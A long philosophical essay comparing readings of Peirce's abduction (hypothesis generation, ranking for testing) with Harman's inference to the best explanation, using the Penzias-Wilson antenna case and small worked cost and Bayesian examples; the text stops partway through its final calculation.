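The experiments are good evidence that people can use information without being aware that they have it. Peirce suggested that something similar had happened on the boat, where he had noticed something about the thief but could not say what it was. His story is much weaker evidence than the experiments. A single correct guess at odds of about one in twenty is not astonishing, and Peirce chose to tell this story because the guess was right. He also never explains why he lined up only the Black waiters, which shortened his list of suspects and could easily have left the thief off it.

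Both cases involve choosing well from a list of hypotheses rather than inventing one. Peirce had some twenty men in front of him, and the subject of the experiment had two possible answers. The cases therefore support only the restrictive function. In both, the useful information was also there to be perceived, but a physicist with a strange instrument reading may have nothing comparable in front of him.

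One example in *Guessing* is closer to invention. Someone enters a room and sees three-quarters of a copy of a well-known Raphael sticking out from behind a map on the wall. He supposes at once that the missing quarter is behind the map, and six months later he may be ready to swear that he saw the whole picture. This is a new hypothesis about the wall, but he forms it easily because he knows what the picture looks like. He would presumably do less well with something he had never seen.

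### What evolution prepared people to guess

Peirce explained the instinct by the mind's development. He argued that if the universe follows certain pervasive laws and the human mind developed under their influence, we should expect people to have a natural tendency to guess those laws correctly or nearly so (CP 5.604). In *Guessing* he connected this tendency with two animal instincts. The power to guess truths of physics helps in getting food, and to raise offspring, the higher animals need some insight into what their fellows are thinking.

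Mohammadian explains the role of natural selection. People who had to try out every possible hypothesis about hunting would sooner or later have tried killing a mammoth with their bare hands. Those who mostly thought of sensible hypotheses would have had a great advantage. He adds that preferring good hypotheses about such things requires at least implicitly preferring the laws of nature they rest on.

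That last step is doubtful. A hunter can throw a spear accurately without any tendency to guess the law of inertia, and for many centuries educated people believed that a moving body needed something to keep pushing it. Natural selection would have favored guesses that worked in a hunt, whether or not they resembled the underlying laws.

Peirce himself thought that the argument implied limits. At CP 2.753 he says that survival required some crude notions of force, matter, space and time, and some notion of how other people would act. He concluded that all human knowledge so far was in a wide sense "either mechanical or anthropological," and that it would probably remain so. (Mohammadian dates this paragraph to 1893, but it belongs to the 1883 essay on probable inference.)

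In 1883, however, Peirce did not yet base abduction on the instinct. Paavola quotes him rejecting the idea in the same essay, because he held that the inference was valid "whatever the constitution of the universe." By about 1896 he had changed his mind, and wrote that we could hope to reach the truth by abduction only if there was some natural agreement between our ideas and nature's laws (CP 1.81).

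In an 1898 lecture he added that the instinct weakens as science moves away from the surface of nature. It then "ceases to give any decided answers," and if it did give any, we would have no reason to think them close to the truth (CP 7.508). Physicists at the time pictured molecules as very small versions of ordinary objects, and Maxwell had compared their encounters to collisions between billiard balls. Peirce thought physicists had already learned nearly everything they could from this approach. Mohammadian takes him to be asking for a new method rather than announcing that physics was nearly finished, and notes that neither relativity nor quantum mechanics relied on common-sense intuitions.

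If Peirce was right about these limits, they are a problem for the generative reading. People did think of relativity and quantum mechanics, so either insight reaches further than the evolutionary argument suggests or hypotheses can come from somewhere else. Peirce's example of the physicist (CP 5.172) raises the same difficulty. Our ancestors never had to guess about new laboratory phenomena, so his argument gives the least reason to expect good guesses in the kind of case where he needed them.

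Peirce's view of genius does not fit the argument well either. In *Guessing* he compares our faculty of guessing to a bird's powers of song and flight, which its whole species shares. But according to Mohammadian, Peirce thought that finding laws of nature took "a Galileo, a Kepler, a Faraday, a Maxwell," and that even the physicist Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, lacked the talent for it. An evolved instinct could vary from person to person, but if only a handful of people have enough of it to discover laws, its usefulness to ordinary hunters does little to explain those discoveries.

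Paavola cites several passages in which Peirce presents the guessing instinct as a hypothesis, and in *Guessing* Peirce calls his explanation "vague" and "but a surmise." His argument has the form of an abduction: the success of science is surprising, and an instinct for guessing would make it a matter of course. By Peirce's own standards, this gives us reason to suspect that we have such an instinct, but the hypothesis still needs testing.

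### Whether a guess can be an inference

Even if the instinct exists, using it may not be reasoning. Peirce held that reasoning is "essentially deliberate and self-controlled" (CP 5.108). Kapitan likewise describes inference in The Commens Encyclopedia as a controlled process that we can hold to normative standards. But Peirce also said that an inquirer "cannot give any exact reason for his best guesses" (CP 5.173). If abduction consists of such guesses, it does not seem to be an inference, though Peirce always insisted that it was one. Mohammadian considers this objection fatal to the generative reading.

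The story of the watch strengthens the objection. When the head of the Pinkerton office asked Peirce why he suspected the man, he answered that he had "no reason whatever" but was entirely confident. On his account, conscious effort also gets in the way of good guessing. He believed that trying hard had at first prevented him from identifying the thief, and that the subjects in the experiments guessed well because they had given up straining to feel a difference.

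Peirce's analysis of inference at CP 2.444 provides a reply. He divides an inference into colligation, observation and judgment. In a deduction, the reasoner brings the premises together (colligation), sees that if they are true the conclusion must be true as well (observation), and so accepts the conclusion (judgment). Observation is involuntary even in deduction. The reasoner can decide which premises to put together and whether to accept the result, but not what she sees. Once she has in mind that all goats have horns and that this animal is a goat, she cannot help seeing that it has horns.

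In 1898 Peirce described abduction in the same terms (CP 5.581). The inquirer brings together facts she has observed separately, and then cannot help thinking of a hypothesis. Peirce calls this "a surrender to the Insistence of an Idea." In the Turkish example, Peirce would bring together the rider, the canopy and the four horsemen. He would then think of the governor whether he wanted to or not, and he could judge whether to take the idea seriously. An involuntary step should not disqualify abduction if it does not disqualify deduction.

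This reply answers the objection that an inference cannot contain anything uncontrolled, but it does not show that generating a hypothesis is an inference on its own. Mohammadian, who sets out the reply to defend his two-stage reading, agrees that generation alone is not an inference. A defender of the generative reading could try to do without the ranking by counting the inquirer's willingness to entertain the idea as the judgment that completes the inference, but generation would then include a small act of evaluation.

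The involuntary steps in deduction and abduction also differ in whether everyone should reach the same result. Two people who put the same premises together ought to see the same conclusion, and if one doesn't, the other can show her where she went wrong. But two people who consider the same rider might think of a governor and a bridegroom without either making a mistake. They can check afterward whether each hypothesis would explain the canopy, but this doesn't check how they arrived at it.

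Peirce seems to have recognized part of this problem. In 1908 he wrote that being unable to resist a suggestion is not a logical justification for yielding to it. He thought that pleading this amounted to confessing that we had failed to train ourselves to control our thoughts. He added that the strength of the impulse is a symptom of its being instinctive. A strong impulse would then be worth taking seriously if the instinct is good, but anyone can feel strongly inclined to believe something false.

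### What an inquirer can do about it

Even if nobody can control when an idea arrives, an inquirer may still be able to control what comes before it. Paavola develops this possibility with Hintikka's distinction between definitory and strategic rules. Definitory rules specify which moves are allowed, such as how each chess piece may move. Strategic rules are about playing well. Someone could know every definitory rule of chess and still play badly. Paavola thinks that critics have asked too little about the strategic side of abduction.

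One strategy Paavola finds in Peirce is to begin with anomalies. Explaining everything that might be relevant would take far too long, so an inquirer concentrates on the details that do not fit and hopes that explaining them will solve the whole case, as fictional detectives do. In Peirce's terms, this is advice about colligation. It could well improve the guesses that follow, but it is only guidance on where to look. Paavola accepts that abduction cannot provide a manual or algorithm for discovery, and Hanson had said the same of his own account.

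*Guessing* comes closest to offering practical instructions. Peirce says he kept himself as passive and receptive as possible while he talked to the waiters, and that the answer came when he stopped searching his mind for clues and made himself choose. Someone who already had a list of suspects could imitate this, but without any hypotheses she would have nothing to choose from. Knowing that hypotheses come from insight would not help her much.

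She would also need to know when to trust the result. Peirce remarks near the end of the essay that we should always trust the instinct if we could be sure of distinguishing its promptings from "the self-flatteries of personal desire," but he doesn't explain how to do this. On the boat he felt no doubt, but he might have felt just as certain if he had picked the wrong man.

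## Abduction as ranking for testing

On the pursuit reading, abduction is the reasoning by which an inquirer decides which of several plausible guesses to test first. Daniel McKaughan, whom Mohammadian quotes, says abduction "makes practically grounded comparative recommendations about which available hypotheses are to be tested." Mohammadian says Larry Laudan and Peter Achinstein also read Peirce this way.

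On this reading, the inquirer ranks hypotheses that are already available, so Frankfurt's objection to the generative reading does not apply. She can also rank them deliberately and give her reasons, as Peirce required of any inference.

Defenders of the ranking view can cite Peirce's remark about the docket of cases to be tried (CP 5.602), from the Lowell lecture of 1903. A court that puts a case on its docket has not decided it, so the remark is good evidence that abduction does not require belief. It is weaker evidence for ranking, because a docket can list cases in any order. The support for ranking comes from Peirce's remarks on economy in the lines just before.

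Peirce uses the word more broadly a little later in the same lecture. In *MS 475-476 (1903)* he imagines someone asking whether we must withhold every opinion until one of its predictions has come true. He answers by taking abduction to include "any mode or degree of acceptance of a proposition as a truth" because the proposition would explain the facts. He calls the justification for such acceptance one "of desperation," since people who never accepted anything in this way could know nothing of positive fact. He signals that he is using the word in a special sense "here," so he is not taking back the remark about the docket. But the pursuit reading does not fit everything he called abduction in this lecture.

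### Why economy belongs to logic

In his 1902 grant application, which outlines a series of memoirs on logic, Peirce explains why a logician should care about the cost of experiments. In one outline, *On the Justification of Abduction*, he says that abduction "only concludes interrogatively" but adds that idle questions do harm, so an inquirer needs a reason to ask a question. In another, he argues that discovering something only speeds up what would have happened sooner or later anyway, so the art of discovery is "purely a question of economics." This argument depends on his confidence that inquiry would eventually reach the truth. Not everyone shares that confidence, but inquirers who doubt it also have to work within a limited budget.

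The application also divides the work between critic, the branch of logic concerned with whether an argument is justified, and methodeutic, the branch concerned with whether it is advantageous. Peirce says that any hypothesis that explains the facts is justified by the standards of critic, and that methodeutic must then be used to select one suited to experiment. If the 1903 schema belongs to critic alone, it can admit absurd hypotheses, which methodeutic would then rank last.

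The division also poses a problem for the pursuit reading. In the same outline, Peirce calls abduction "the inference which starts a scientific hypothesis," and he says that abduction, unlike deduction and induction, calls for a "subsequent choice." If the choice comes after abduction, then the inquirer ranks hypotheses that abduction has already produced. In a different draft, however, he says that economy should govern "the conduct of abduction" itself, so the application does not settle whether ranking is part of abduction.

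### Peirce's criteria

Peirce gives his fullest list of criteria for choosing a hypothesis in his 1901 paper on ancient documents (CP 7.220). A hypothesis must be open to experimental test, it must explain the surprising facts, and the inquirer must consider economy. Economy depends on the cost of testing the hypothesis, its value "in itself," and its effect on other projects.

An easy test is a reason to take up even a barely admissible hypothesis, because disposing of it clears the way for others. Peirce's example is the decipherment of cuneiform, where scholars gained a great deal early on by quickly refuting one or two hypotheses that nobody had thought likely. Other hypotheses take far more work to test. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, an excerpt from his 1901 piece on Hume and miracles, Peirce says that getting rid of a single hypothesis fairly often takes the life's work of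 several able men.

Peirce uses "value" to mean whatever leads us to expect that a hypothesis is true. The hypothesis may seem natural and reasonable, known facts may make it probable, or it may fit what we already believe. Peirce gives this factor some weight but distrusts it, since a hypothesis often seems likely only because it agrees with our preconceptions. Experience shows, he says, that "likelihoods are treacherous guides," and he thought that nothing had wasted so much time in research as attachment to them. In the Lowell lecture, *MS 475-476 (1903)*, he makes an exception to this distrust when a man claims to turn lead into gold. Peirce would reply, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold," because well-supported inductions count against the claim.

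The effect on other projects matters because most hypotheses fail, and some failures are more useful than others. Peirce recommends three qualities here:

- **Caution** means splitting a hypothesis into small parts and risking one at a time. Peirce compares this to the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the field, can pick out one object from 2^20, or about a million.
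- **Breadth** means asking whether the same explanation covers similar phenomena elsewhere. Scientists proposed the kinetic theory of gases to explain Boyle's law, but it attracted much more interest when they found that it also explained other things.
- **Incomplexity** means starting with a hypothesis that has few parts. Someone who suspects that y = a + bx² might do better to try y = cx first, because the errors it leaves will be easier to interpret.

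Peirce distinguishes incomplexity from simplicity, by which he means how easily the human mind grasps a hypothesis. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* he gives two reasons for testing the simplest hypothesis first. Our instinct for guessing favors simple hypotheses, and we can most easily work out what they predict, so they are the easiest to eliminate if they are wrong.

Bellucci and Pietarinen (2021) arrange the criteria differently, under three maxims of methodeutic. Testability makes reasoning more secure, simplicity makes it more fruitful, and economy makes it advantageous even where the other two no longer apply. Neither arrangement determines how much weight to give each criterion. Peirce says that one consideration "has to be balanced against another," and at CP 7.223 he skips the general principles for combining them.

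### The noise in the antenna

Mohammadian illustrates the pursuit reading with the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were using a large horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, and it picked up noise that they couldn't explain. Radio astronomers express noise as a temperature. According to Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), the two men expected about 3.3 kelvin from the atmosphere, the ground and the antenna's walls, but measured about 7.5.

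Some of the possible explanations took almost no work to check. Penzias and Wilson had already measured the atmosphere's contribution, and earlier surveys at lower frequencies implied that the galaxy's would be tiny. To check for man-made noise, they pointed the antenna at New York City and found nothing unusual. A pair of pigeons had been roosting in the horn and covered the inside with droppings. Removing the birds and cleaning the horn took more work and reduced the noise only a little.

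That seemed to leave the antenna, especially its riveted joints, whose losses they had no way to evaluate. They put off working on the joints because they were partway through measuring the strength of several radio sources and wanted to finish before disturbing the antenna further. In the spring of 1965 they cleaned it thoroughly, put aluminum tape over the joints and took the throat apart, again with little effect. By then almost a year had passed, which ruled out another explanation without extra work. A high-altitude nuclear explosion in 1962 had left charged particles around the Earth, but radiation from them should have faded considerably in that time.

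Mohammadian says that the New York hypothesis was the best one to test first because it was the easiest and cheapest. That is sensible, but Wilson does not say that they chose the order for that reason. The clearest case of economy in his account is the delay in testing the antenna's joints. The antenna was by then the main suspect, but he and Penzias left it alone for months because testing it could have interfered with their other work. Peirce's list includes this consideration too.

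Economy can also justify using more resources. The engineer E. A. Ohm had earlier found an excess of 3.3 kelvin with the same antenna, but it was smaller than his experimental error and attracted little attention. Penzias and Wilson had a reference source cooled with liquid helium, which let them measure the excess clearly. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer applies Peirce's economy of research to the choice of experiments and argues that some virtues make an experiment worth doing by increasing what we learn from it, and others by reducing the resources it needs. The helium source seems to have given the experiment a virtue of the first kind.

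None of the hypotheses that Penzias and Wilson tested was right. The correct one reached them by chance, when Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke of MIT while they were talking about other things. Burke had heard of work at Princeton by P. J. E. Peebles, in Robert Dicke's group, on radiation left over from a hot early universe. (Mohammadian says that the group had predicted 3.5 kelvin, but according to Wilson, Peebles's preprint gave a minimum of 10.)

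### Why the likeliest hypothesis may have to wait

Peirce gave no formula for combining cost with likelihood. The simple model below, a modern reconstruction with invented numbers, shows one way to do it. An inquirer has three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each test is conclusive, and she stops once she has found the truth.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Cost of test | Probability ÷ cost |
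|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 |

Suppose she tests the likeliest first, in the order B, C, A. She always pays 10 for B. Half the time B is false and she also pays 3 for C, and one time in five C is false too and she pays 1 for A. Her expected cost is:

10 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 11.7

If she divides each probability by its cost and starts with the highest result, the order is A, C, B:

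1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.4

So she should test A first, although it is the least likely of the three. If she had to bet on one before testing, she should bet on B.

*Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for ordering tests by this ratio. For two hypotheses, k and j, with probabilities p and costs c, testing k first has an expected cost of c_k + (1 − p_k)c_j, and testing j first has an expected cost of c_j + (1 − p_j)c_k. Canceling the common terms shows that k should go first when p_k/c_k is greater than p_j/c_j. The same comparison works for any two neighbors in a longer list, since swapping them does not affect the expected cost of the other tests. The rule is older than the paper, which takes its framework from a 1979 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman and cites a 1964 report that the mathematician David Blackwell already knew the best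 policy.

The rule agrees well with Peirce's example of one hypothesis that takes two or three days to test and another that takes a month. Peirce held that the quicker test could go first even if its hypothesis was "a good deal less" likely. Under the rule, a three-day test should go before a thirty-day test unless its hypothesis is less than a tenth as likely as the other.

But the rule gives likelihood more influence than Peirce wanted, because halving a hypothesis's probability affects its ranking exactly as much as doubling the cost of testing it. In the example, the best order puts the cheapest test, A, first, but if A had a probability of only 0.02 and B had 0.68, the best order would be C, B, A. Peirce could object that the probabilities we assign to untested hypotheses are mostly subjective, and that a rule relying on them so heavily will often mislead us.

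The model also makes assumptions that real inquiries do not always meet. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same rule for finding the faulty part in a broken system, and states one of them, that the cost of a test does not depend on when it is done. For Penzias and Wilson, the cost did depend on timing, because taking the antenna apart early would have put their other measurements at risk. The model also assumes that each test examines just one hypothesis, but a good player of twenty questions does much better by asking questions that eliminate half the possibilities at once.

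Finally, the list has to include the truth. If the inquirer were sure that it did, she could skip the last test and accept the remaining hypothesis by elimination. Her expected cost would then fall to 3.4 in the order A, C, B, compared with 11.5 if she tested B first and then C. Penzias and Wilson were in a similar position after they had ruled out the city, the atmosphere and the galaxy, and they would have blamed the antenna if they had trusted elimination.

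### What the reading leaves out

Mohammadian objects that the pursuit reading omits the generation of hypotheses, which Peirce discusses alongside economy, sometimes in the same paragraph. In a note to CP 7.220, Peirce says that abduction "originates every proposition" and that even a careless abduction will suggest the true hypothesis in the end. He adds that logic can help this happen more economically. A defender of the pursuit reading could reply that a *logic* of abduction should concentrate on economy, since Peirce thought economy was all that logic had to offer science. That is a fair account of what logic contributes, but in the same note Peirce still credits abduction with originating the hypotheses.

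The ranking reading is also hard to reconcile with Peirce's view that finding laws of nature takes genius. Mohammadian argues that if abduction were just ranking by rules, anyone of normal intelligence could do it with practice. Mohammadian underestimates how hard ranking can be, especially as Peirce never gave a general rule for weighing his criteria against each other. But Peirce writes of hypotheses "made by clear genius" (CP 7.220), which suggests that the talent lay in making them, and he did not admire Kepler for testing orbits in an economical order.

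Mohammadian's most serious objection is that this reading removes insight from science. He argues that it leaves no place for insight in abduction, and that Peirce never discusses insight in connection with deduction or induction.

This charge is less damaging than it looks, because an inquirer can use insight to rank hypotheses as well as to produce them. *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* says that we rely on our power of guessing right when "selecting the hypothesis to be tested," and CP 7.220 counts instinctive considerations as part of a hypothesis's value. A defender of the pursuit reading can therefore treat insight as one of the criteria for ranking and so keep its restrictive function.

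She can also account for the limits that Peirce thought insight placed on science, which Mohammadian says the pursuit reading cannot do. Peirce says in the same paragraph that science would stop progressing if choosing naturally appealing hypotheses no longer saved an enormous amount of experimentation. On this account the limit is economic, since without a reliable instinct we would have too many hypotheses to test.

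The inventive function is harder to fit into this reading. In the Lowell lecture, shortly after the remark about the docket, Peirce discusses how people came to think that an undisturbed particle moves in a straight line. Light travels in straight lines, so our eyes make such lines prominent, and when we "come to form a hypothesis" about the particle, a straight path seems natural. Peirce is explaining how the straight path would occur to someone in the first place, although someone who already had a straight path and several curved ones on her list could also use this preference to decide which to test first.

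## Harman's inference to the best explanation, and what it does when the truth is not on the list

People who use inference to the best explanation (IBE) rank hypotheses and then believe the one they rank highest. Someone who ranks hypotheses only to decide what to test first doesn't have to believe any of them. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman gave IBE its name in a 1965 paper, which mentions abduction only once.

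### What Harman wanted to show

According to Harman, a person who makes an inference to the best explanation starts from the fact that a hypothesis would explain the evidence and concludes that the hypothesis is true. Usually several hypotheses would explain the same evidence, so she "must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is justified. Her premise is therefore that this hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other.

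To judge whether one hypothesis is sufficiently better than another, Harman suggested asking which is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more, and which is less ad hoc. He admitted that it was a problem to say exactly what these considerations amount to, and he left it there. Kenneth Aizawa notes in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* that Harman doesn't say how to weigh them against each other either. (The chapter belongs to Aizawa's book *Compositional Abduction and Scientific Interpretation* (2025), as does *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*.)

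Harman could be brief because he had a different target, enumerative induction, which goes from "all observed A's are B's" to "all A's are B's." He argued that it is not a warranted form of inference in its own right, and that where it seems warranted, it is a special case of inference to the best explanation.

Harman began with inferences that enumerative induction does not seem to cover. A detective concludes from the evidence that the butler did it. A scientist infers that atoms exist. We believe a witness because we think the best explanation of her testimony is that she saw what she describes. The atoms are the most convincing example, since the scientist has no observed atoms to generalize from.

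Inference to the best explanation can also cover the cases that enumerative induction was meant for. Suppose that every A we have seen is a B. Harman thought that inductive logic gave a disappointing account of when we may infer that all A's are B's. His own answer was that we may do so when this hypothesis is better, given all the evidence, than rivals such as that someone picked the sample to mislead us. This accounts well for why a suspicious sample should stop us from generalizing, but it is less clear that the generalization *explains* the sample. For example, the fact that all elephants are gray hardly tells us why the ones at the zoo are gray.

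Harman's other argument concerns knowledge. He imagines reading on a department notice board that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire will give a talk in Princeton that night, and inferring that Hampshire will give a talk somewhere that night. Unknown to him, the Princeton talk was canceled weeks ago, but Hampshire is speaking at New York University instead. Harman's conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not *know* it, because he inferred it from the false belief that Hampshire would speak in Princeton.

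Harman thought that IBE makes such intermediate steps visible. When we learn something from a book, we first infer that the sentence is there because the author believed it, not because of a misprint. Someone who merely projects a past correlation between appearing in a book and being true leaves this step out.

### How a rough correspondence became an identity

Harman mentioned abduction only once, when he wrote that IBE "corresponds approximately to" what others had called abduction, the method of hypothesis, hypothetic inference, the method of elimination, eliminative induction and theoretical inference. He did not cite Peirce or anyone else. He preferred his own term because he thought it avoided most of the misleading suggestions of the others.

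Later writers dropped the "approximately" and equated IBE with abduction. In 1983 the philosopher of science Ian Hacking wrote that the idea of IBE was "quite old" and that Peirce had called it the method of hypothesis, or abduction. Mohammadian quotes this remark in *Abduction*, an article on how the two are related, and finds a similar view in Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991 and 2004), one of the most developed accounts of IBE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), by Igor Douven, uses "abduction" to mean IBE and discusses Peirce in a supplement.

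In *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?* (2015), William McAuliffe traces this misunderstanding through Harman, Bas van Fraassen, Paul Thagard and Lipton, who all either failed to cite Peirce or cited him incorrectly. McAuliffe concludes that Peirce was not to blame.

Aizawa considers this unfair to Harman, who never equated the two and was not writing history. Peirce described abduction as the operation of adopting an explanatory hypothesis, which roughly corresponds to IBE. Aizawa seems right about Harman, but the defense does not extend to Hacking. Even a careful reader like Mohammadian makes Harman's sentence look stronger than it is by quoting only the first three names on the list, all of which Peirce used. Mohammadian takes the passage to suggest that abduction and IBE are almost identical, but the omitted names include "the method of elimination"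 and "eliminative induction," which fit Harman's demand for rejecting rivals much better than they fit Peirce's schema.

Peirce may also be more to blame for the conflation than McAuliffe allows. According to Shaffer, Tomis Kapitan concluded that Peirce himself conflated IBE with the generation of hypotheses. In his 1903 Lowell lecture, Peirce stretched "abduction" to cover accepting a proposition as true because it would explain the facts, which gives Kapitan some support. Peirce's early theory is even closer to IBE because its arguments ended in unqualified assertions, and McAuliffe credits Thagard with noticing that the early work is in one sense a precursor. But in The Commens Encyclopedia, Kapitan says that describing the mature theory as inference to the best explanation is "at best, misleading."

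Mohammadian offers a deeper explanation of how the two ideas became separate. In 1936 Ernest Nagel reviewed the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book on probability and suggested that Peirce's remarks on testing theories came closer to what scientists do. Reichenbach, replying in January 1938, took Nagel to be talking about abduction and complained that Peirce had confused the psychology of discovery with the logical relation between theories and facts. To avoid this confusion, he separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification" and left discovery to psychologists. Many philosophers of science followed him. An account of explanatory reasoning written after that would naturally start with hypotheses that had already been proposed.

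The other change, on Mohammadian's account, is that philosophers came to take seriously the possibility that several theories fit all the evidence equally well (underdetermination). Peirce expected testing to eventually leave "the sole true explanation" (CP 7.219), so he needed a ranking only to decide the order of the tests. Lipton needed one to choose among the hypotheses that passed the tests, because he expected there to be several.

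This fits Lipton, whose account Mohammadian is analyzing, better than it fits Harman. In the 1965 paper, Harman does not discuss underdetermination or say that hypotheses must have passed any tests before they are compared.

### The two inferences side by side

The differences are easiest to see if we compare Harman's definition with Peirce's schema of 1903.

| | The 1903 schema | Harman's IBE |
|---|---|---|
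| What goes in | A surprising fact and one hypothesis that would make it a matter of course | Any evidence, surprising or not, and usually several hypotheses that would explain it |
| Comparison with rivals | None | The reasoner must be able to reject every rival |
| What comes out | There is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true | The hypothesis is true |
| Resulting attitude | Willingness to look into it | Belief |

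Peirce's schema lets him suspect all three of his candidates for the Turkish rider at once. Inference to the best explanation lets him believe at most one, and none if no candidate is clearly better than the others.

Whether Peirce believes a hypothesis or only suspects it affects what he can do next. Harman's examples depend on using one conclusion as a step toward another, as when Harman goes from the notice about Hampshire to a belief about Hampshire's evening. If Peirce believed the rider was the governor, he could infer that the governor was not at his palace and perhaps put off a visit there, but if he only suspects it, he should ask someone first.

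Other philosophers have weakened Harman's conclusion. Cabrera's overview, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, quotes a version by William Lycan that concludes the hypothesis is "probably" true, and mentions a still weaker view on which the evidence merely gives the best hypothesis some support. Even this weakest conclusion concerns how likely the hypothesis is, though it can sound like Peirce's "reason to suspect." Peirce later proposed that the conclusion should instead recommend an inquiry.

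Hacking's version is the closest to Peirce's schema. As Mohammadian quotes it, someone who finds one explanation for what is "otherwise inexplicable" should conclude that the explanation is probably right. Like Peirce's schema, this starts from a puzzle and a single hypothesis, and it differs only in drawing a stronger conclusion. The similarity makes it easier to see why Hacking thought Peirce had the same idea.

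Peirce also recommended simplicity and breadth, but for a different purpose than Harman. He wanted to test simple hypotheses early partly because they are the easiest to eliminate, which is a good reason even if they are usually false. Harman needs simplicity to count in favor of a hypothesis's truth, which is harder to defend. Douven cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. Even if a preference for simplicity misleads people about what to believe, it might still save them time in the laboratory.

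Jaakko Hintikka tried to separate abduction from IBE in another way. As Mohammadian reports the argument, we explain a fact by finding auxiliary facts and then deducing the fact from these and a background theory. Neither step adds to what we already have in the way abduction does, so IBE cannot be abduction. This seems to confuse explaining with inferring. Believing that the man is the governor because this would explain the canopy is certainly ampliative, even though deducing the canopy from that hypothesis may not be.

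### Whether IBE is Peirce's induction

Minnameier (2002), in *Peirce-Suit of Truth*, argues that inference to the best explanation belongs under induction in Peirce's scheme, not abduction.

Part of the argument is historical, since Peirce later reclassified the early inference that most resembles IBE, the one about the goat, as qualitative induction. The rest concerns the roles of abduction and induction. Abduction suggests a hypothesis, and induction, as Peirce said at CP 5.171, only determines a value. Minnameier also quotes a 1905 passage (CP 2.759) in which Peirce says that after the tests the inquirer may regard the hypothesis as proved, as on the way to being proved, as unworthy of further attention, or as needing a definite change. These are judgments about whether to accept a hypothesis, and IBE is supposed to produce the same kind of judgment.

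Harman and Minnameier use "induction" in different senses, so they do not contradict each other when Harman classes induction under IBE and Minnameier does the reverse. Harman meant generalizing from observed cases, and Minnameier means Peirce's testing of predictions.

The proposal puts IBE at the right stage, but IBE still differs from Peirce's induction. Induction needs predictions that could have failed, while IBE can work entirely with facts the reasoner already has. Cabrera's example is Darwin, who argued at the end of *On the Origin of Species* that a false theory would hardly explain so many large classes of facts. These included the similar bones in a human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin. Darwin knew such facts before he wrote the book. By the standard Peirce set in 1901, a fact supports a hypothesis only if someone has predicted it, so this part of Darwin's case would not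 count as induction.

Harman's IBE also differs from Peirce's induction in its conclusion, which is the belief that the hypothesis is true. Minnameier holds that Peirce's induction leads to expectations about future cases rather than to the truth of the theory, and equates the two only if IBE is changed so that it no longer includes a claim to approximate truth.

Aizawa rejects this debate's assumption that abduction is for generating hypotheses and IBE is for confirming them. He thinks scientists also use abduction to confirm hypotheses, and that philosophers should learn how scientists reason by reading scientific papers rather than Peirce or Harman.

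Aizawa's examples in *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* include research on the Hermann grid, a pattern of crossing bars on which people see smudges that are not there. Baumgartner proposed that ganglion cells in the retina produce the illusion. Spillmann reasoned that shortening the bars should then weaken the smudges, and found that it did. Aizawa fits both inferences to Peirce's 1903 schema, since both the smudges and their weakening would be a matter of course if ganglion cells produced the illusion. Baumgartner's inference introduced the hypothesis, whereas Spillmann's confirmed one that vision scientists already had.

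Peirce would call Spillmann's experiment an induction, but the label matters less than Aizawa's point that neither scientist had to eliminate rival explanations first. When someone proposes a rival, scientists sometimes point to a feature of the experiment that rules it out. If a critic suggests that a rat found its way through a maze by following a smell, they can reply that they cleaned the maze between trials. But sometimes they agree that the critic has a good point and that they should run another experiment. The evidence that justifies belief may then come from a long series of experiments, none of which would have been enough alone.

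Aizawa sets aside whether the individual inferences are warranted, so his examples are good evidence that scientists treat explanatory success as support, but not that the support is strong. The Hermann grid is a reason for caution. Spillmann's result fitted the ganglion cell theory, but Schiller and Carvey later argued that this theory could not explain why the illusion weakens when the grid is rotated, and that a different theory could.

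### A fourth hypothesis

Harman's requirement that a reasoner be able to reject rival hypotheses does not help with those she has never thought of. Aizawa makes this point about an example by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in which someone sees footprints on a beach and infers that a person has walked there. Schurz suggests that her mind has unconsciously scanned millions of possible scenarios and thrown out the improbable ones. One far-fetched scenario is that foot-shaped portions of the sand decayed radioactively. If she has never heard of radioactive decay, she cannot have considered and rejected this scenario, even unconsciously.

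Omitting that hypothesis does no harm, because it is absurd. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what can happen when a good hypothesis is missing. It uses Bayes' theorem. Each hypothesis has a *prior*, its probability before the evidence, and a *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, then dividing by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses, gives the *posterior*, the hypothesis's probability after the evidence.

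IBE differs from Bayes' theorem, which has no term for explanation, but Lipton proposed that judgments about explanation should guide the choice of priors and likelihoods. Suppose an inquirer uses Harman's virtues to choose them for three hypotheses, one of which she assumes is true. Later she thinks of a fourth, H4, gives it a prior of 0.1, and multiplies the other priors by 0.9 so that the total is still 1.

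| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior, three hypotheses | Posterior | Prior, four hypotheses | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| H2 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| H3 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| H4 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.82 |

With three hypotheses, H2 wins:

(0.3 × 0.02) ÷ (0.005 + 0.006 + 0.001) = 0.006 ÷ 0.012 = 0.50

With the fourth on the list, H4 takes most of the probability:

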